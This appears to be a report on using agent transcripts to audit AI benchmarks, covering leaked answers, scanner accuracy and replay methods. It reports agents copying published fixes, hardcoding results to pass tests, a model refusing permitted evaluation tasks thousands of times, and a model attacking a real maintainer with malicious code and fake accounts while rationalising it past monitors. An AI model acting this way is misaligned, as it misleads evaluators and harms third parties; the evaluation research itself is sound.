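Hong also found that no model met the standard for Epoch's employees. That result depends on which tasks were left in the test, though not on which model was ahead. Before the October results came out, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep falling short on it even as they take over more of the work.

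The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge AI work on freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Better harnesses contributed to the rise, so the model doesn't account for all of it.

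## Studies of what transcript review finds and misses

An expert can judge whether finished work is good, but often can't tell how the agent produced it. A correct answer looks the same whether the agent worked it out, copied it or guessed it. An empty answer may come from a model that couldn't do the task, a model that refused, or a browser that crashed. The transcript usually shows which happened.

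### Passes and failures that mislead

One CORE-Bench task asks the agent to run three scripts from a published paper and then report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, found both labels in the code and never ran the scripts. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, use this as an example of a leaked answer, one of the four kinds of flaw they looked for:

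- Leaked answers: the agent can find the solution in its files, on the web or in its memory of training data.
- Guessing: there are so few plausible answers that a guess often passes.
- Tool failures: a missing package, broken website or misconfigured machine stops the agent.
- Unclear answer format: the task doesn't state the units, precision or wording that the grader expects.

Leaks and guesses raise a score, while tool failures and unclear formats usually lower it. CORE-Bench has all four problems. For example, agents passed some tasks by guessing that a paper would report a p-value as "<0.05", and failed others by answering "light blue" where the grader expected "blue".

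On a SWE-bench Verified task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's version history and found the commit in which the developers had later fixed the bug. It then wrote the same patch, including the developers' explanatory comment. The unit tests could not distinguish this patch from an original solution.

### Nine benchmarks and 1,634 transcripts

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses a later, larger collection of these runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used a program called Docent to have a language model check 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks against written criteria.

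Transcript review found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On the other two benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. In more than 60% of the failures on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction.

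Obstacles did not necessarily cause 40% of the failures. Agents on SciCode and CORE-Bench almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task, so a fault in the transcript of a failed run may not have caused the failure. Agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, but the checking may also not have been the cause, because some tasks may be easier both to solve and to check.

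Kapoor and colleagues manually checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged. Their check shows how many of the flags were right, but not how many problems Docent missed, because the sample included only flagged transcripts.

Kapoor and colleagues' most expensive discovery was that a harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave the agent worked examples, some of which were tasks from the benchmark itself. They noticed only after they had paid for the runs, and had to discard all the results from that harness. Because the model receives the examples as part of its input, a reader could have found the leak by comparing one transcript from a cheap trial run with the task list.

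Reviewers can also use transcripts to distinguish failures that receive the same score. An agent gets zero whether it gives no answer or leaks a user's credit card details. Some agents in the study booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would matter far more to a customer than a few points of accuracy.

### A model that refused to try

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a UK AISI case study published by Jerome Wynne and Cozmin Ududec in October 2025, examined 6,390 transcripts. Nine anonymised models had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In each task, an agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

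Wynne and Ududec first read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a bug or a lack of effort. One model, B4, often refused the task and submitted its refusals through the tool for entering the flag. Wynne and Ududec then counted messages and tool calls across the whole collection. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

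A model that refuses 30% of its attempts and succeeds in half of the rest scores 35%, which makes it look much weaker than it is. Retries help only if the refusals are spread evenly over the tasks, in which case the model would almost never refuse all ten attempts at a task. But when Wynne and Ududec plotted one attempt by B4 at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, B4 had barely used its main tools in seven of them. That would happen only about 1% of the time if B4 refused 30% of attempts at random. It therefore probably never made a serious attempt at some tasks, and its scores on those tasks don't measure its ability.

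B1, B2 and B3 gave up more gradually. They began by working on the task, then called it unsolvable, asked the user for help or wrote long summaries. Wynne and Ududec could count B4's stock refusals with keyword searches, but they needed a language model's labels of individual messages to find this behaviour. They did not validate those labels. They also acknowledge that they had no fixed protocol for the manual reading and no sampling procedure that would let them put an upper limit on how common an unnoticed problem could be.

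Most of this evidence required very little reading. An author with 20 tasks can list how many messages each run had, how many times it called each tool and how it ended, then read the runs that stand out.

### Testing AI scanners against human readers

A scanner is a language model instructed to look for a particular pattern in transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois et al., 2026) describes a procedure and criteria for building one, with a scanner for refusals as the worked example. Mohl and colleagues broadly followed this procedure. They refined their instructions on one group of transcripts, some of which contained flaws they had planted, then stopped changing them and tested them on other transcripts.

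Each of the four kinds of flaw had one scanner based on GPT-5.4 and another based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers supplied 742 grades for comparison: 333 for leaked answers, 167 for tool failures, 163 for unclear formats and 79 for guessing. A grade of 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 3 counted as a flaw.

| Flaw | Share of flaws caught, GPT-5.4 | Share of flaws caught, Sonnet 4.6 | False alarms, GPT-5.4 | False alarms, Sonnet 4.6 |
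|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | 70% | 42% | 16% | 5% |
| Guessing | 93% | 44% | 14% | 6% |
| Tool failure | 74% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| Unclear format | 25% | 45% | 3% | 11% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of sound transcripts that the scanner flagged. When flaws are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most flags are wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts contain a tool failure that matters. The GPT-5.4 scanner would catch about 22 of them and also flag about 107 of the 970 sound ones, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong.

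Some of the catch rates are very uncertain. The reviewers confirmed only ten tool failures, so the interval around GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%. Counting a flag from either scanner raised the catch rate to 78% for tool failures and 61% for unclear formats, but also produced more false alarms.

The graded transcripts were too few to compare accuracy on individual benchmarks precisely, but the mistakes clearly depended on the benchmark, so a scanner that works on one needs to be checked again on another. On CVE-Bench, where the task is to break into a system, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for a leak, probably because the task involves finding hidden information. On Tau2, GPT-5.4 treated a simulated customer's ordinary replies as leaks, while Sonnet 4.6 interpreted the conversation correctly. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 often reported missing packages as tool failures, although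 installing them is part of the task.

The human grades are an imperfect standard, because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a flaw. They settled ambiguous cases together, but Mohl and colleagues don't report how often this happened. In one disputed kind of case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it apparently remembered from training to break into a program. The key was public knowledge, so using it could be either cheating or good security work.

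The reviewers could also see the scanners' output when they graded the test transcripts, but not when they graded the earlier development set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, GPT-5.4's agreement with the reviewers about unclear formats was 0.19 on the development set and 0.74 on the test set. Agreement was higher on the test set in seven of the eight combinations of scanner and flaw. Scanners normally do worse on new material, so the reviewers may have deferred to the scanners. The two sets also contained different benchmarks, which could explain part of the rise.

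Mohl and colleagues recommend using scanners to find suspicious transcripts and having a person verify the flags. They doubt that a scanner can prove a benchmark free of problems.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

A flaw in an evaluation may affect one model's results far more than another's. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each task and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. Across all the runs, Opus found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's version history in 9%.

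Cursor had an interest in the outcome, because it sells a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's and Jain uses the results to argue for private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. Jain also reports no comparison between the auditor and human readers. In the audit's favour, Cursor published a larger drop for its own model than for Anthropic's. When it removed the version history and restricted internet access, Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

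Opus's score fell much less than the 63% suggests. Opus passed 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved the fix for 63% of those, or about 55% of all tasks. If it could solve none of these by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, which implies that Opus could solve roughly three quarters of them without the published fix, provided it still solved the others. A copied answer isn't valid evidence that a model can solve a task, but the model may still have been able to solve it without copying.

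The new restrictions probably also blocked some legitimate uses of the web, which would make the drop overstate the effect of copying. Cursor used copies of the tasks made before a repair that removed later fixes from the version history. Jain adds that agents tried to find the answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

The earlier Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, so its transcripts would probably have shown little sign that the leak mattered. Mohl and colleagues had a similar problem when they planted solutions in the working environment. The agents often did the task honestly anyway, and sometimes failed it as a result, so the transcripts contained little evidence of the leak. Mohl and colleagues suggest exposing such flaws by instructing agents to exploit a benchmark.

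### How many transcripts to read

A reader who finds no flaws can use the same calculation as for zero successes in 20 tasks, but has to allow for flaws they missed.

If a share r of transcripts contains a flaw and the reader notices a share s of the flaws, a randomly chosen transcript produces a finding with probability rs. The number of clean transcripts needed to rule out a flaw rate of r with 95% confidence is therefore

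n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − rs)

If the flaw rate is 5% and a reader catches 80% of flaws, rs is 0.04 and n is 74. For a scanner that catches 50%, n is 119. Mohl and colleagues round these values of n to 75 and 120. The last column below reverses the calculation for someone who has read 20 transcripts and found no flaws.

| Share of flaws the reader catches | Clean transcripts needed to rule out a 5% flaw rate | Highest flaw rate still possible after 20 clean transcripts |
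|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 14% |
| 80% | 74 | 17% |
| 50% | 119 | 28% |
| 17% | 351 | 82% |

The 80% figure for a human reader is an assumption. The Sonnet 4.6 scanner caught 17% of tool failures, so 20 clean reports from such a scanner are almost no evidence that tool failures were absent.

The formula also assumes that a person verifies every apparent flaw and that the transcripts are independent, but runs of the same task are not independent. If a task's files contain its answer, all ten runs of that task have the same leak, so a reader may learn little more from 100 transcripts of ten tasks than from ten transcripts.

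For some flaws, only part of the evaluation is relevant. For example, copied answers could have raised A's score only in its 14 successes. If a reader who catches 80% of copied answers found none in those 14, up to 24% of successes on similar tasks could still be copied.

A reader who goes through every transcript may still miss flaws in those particular runs. If two of A's successes were copied, the same reader would miss both only 4% of the time, but would miss at least one 36% of the time. A second, equally careful reader working independently would reduce that 36% to about 8%.

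Estimating how common a flaw is takes more reading than ruling out a high rate. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 200 transcripts give a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less if the true rate is below 10%. Measuring a scanner's accuracy is harder, because only transcripts with flaws can show what it misses. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed flaws, which could mean reading 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has the flaw.

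### The 20-task example after a review

Suppose the author reads all of A's transcripts and finds that two of the 14 successes copied a published answer and that three of the six failures ran out of memory. The score of 14 out of 20 can then become several different numbers:

| Treatment of the five doubtful runs | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the original results unchanged | 14/20 = 70% | 48–85% |
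| Exclude all five | 12/15 = 80% | 55–93% |
| Count all five as failures | 12/20 = 60% | 39–78% |
| Count all five as successes | 17/20 = 85% | 64–95% |

Excluding the doubtful runs means assuming that the five tasks are no harder for A than the other 15. Tasks that need a lot of memory may well be harder, and A may have looked up the two answers because it was stuck. The range from 60% to 85% avoids this assumption by covering every possible result of five valid attempts. Each end of the range also has sampling error, so the range for predicting A's performance on similar tasks is even wider.

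Like timeouts, the memory failures belong in the score if A will do its real work on the same machine. The copied answers might also count if the author wants bugs fixed by any honest means, including finding an existing fix, but they don't show that A can solve new problems.

The best remedy is to repeat the five runs with the published answers blocked and more memory available. B's transcripts need the same review, because they may also contain copied answers and crashes. If both of A's copied answers were among the five tasks that only A solved, and B's results did not change, counting the copies as failures would leave A ahead by 12 to 11. The models' results would then differ on five tasks, three solved only by A and two only by B.

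### How readers go wrong

Readers remember a strange transcript better than many routine failures, such as missing packages, so they can misjudge how common the strange behaviour is. In the UK AISI study, a model called A1 resigned from a task in a long message that began "My dearest friend". A scan by Wynne and Ududec found emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of A1's messages on the tasks they sampled. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes agents that found the benchmark's answers online, which is also striking, but there were only eight such cases. An author who quotes an example can say how many transcripts they read and how many showed the same behaviour.

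Transcript readers also tend to find what they are looking for. Someone who knows that a run failed will look for the mistake and may blame a step that did no harm. It helps to hide the result from readers, as Cursor did with its auditor, and to hide the models' names, which also helps in grading.

A model's stated reasoning often sounds like an explanation. It may describe what led the model to act, or it may justify a choice the model would have made anyway. Reviewers can't tell which by reading the transcript more carefully, but they can find out by changing the supposed reason and running the model again.

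### Replaying one event

During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. After discovering the attack, UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

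A single event gives little idea of how often the model would behave this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) estimated a rate in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the run many times from just before the model submitted the code. They summarized the transcript up to that point, as agents often do on long tasks, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI model generated the tools' replies, so nothing reached the internet.

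Järviniemi and colleagues also varied the information given to the model. In July, Mythos 5 had written that its targets were simulated characters in the exercise. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. They ran 225 replays with each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

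With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate at that point is very likely above 89%, the one-sided 95% lower bound. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays (12%, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 30%).

If the belief that the maintainer was simulated had caused the attack, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the model. Once the summary contained more than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. It often cited a file in the project that contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Every argument the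 researchers classified as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that allowed the attack.

The researchers suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. They had no access to the details of the model's training and treat this as a hypothesis. If they are right, the same reasoning could mislead scanners. Anthropic found that its monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions appear acceptable.

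The rate of 25 out of 25 applies to one decision point in one run. The chance of such an attack in a fresh run also depends on how often the model reaches that point, which these replays did not measure.

To cover more situations, Järviniemi and colleagues simulated 100 scenarios, each starting after several failed attempts at a cybersecurity task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 runs, five per scenario. Seven other models did so in 0% to 32% of runs. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of the 60% is at most about 5 points, even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way. But an AI pipeline generated the scenarios to resemble the incident, so the 60% does not estimate how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use.

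The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

An author with a workstation can use the same method on a smaller scale. If the harness saves the agent's files as well as its messages, the author can restart one of A's doubtful successes from just before it looked up the answer, ten times with internet access and ten times without. These reruns show how often A copies the answer from that point and whether it can finish without the internet. For the memory failures, the author can restart each run shortly before the crash on a machine with more memory. If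 A still fails most of the time, a lack of memory probably wasn't what stopped it.
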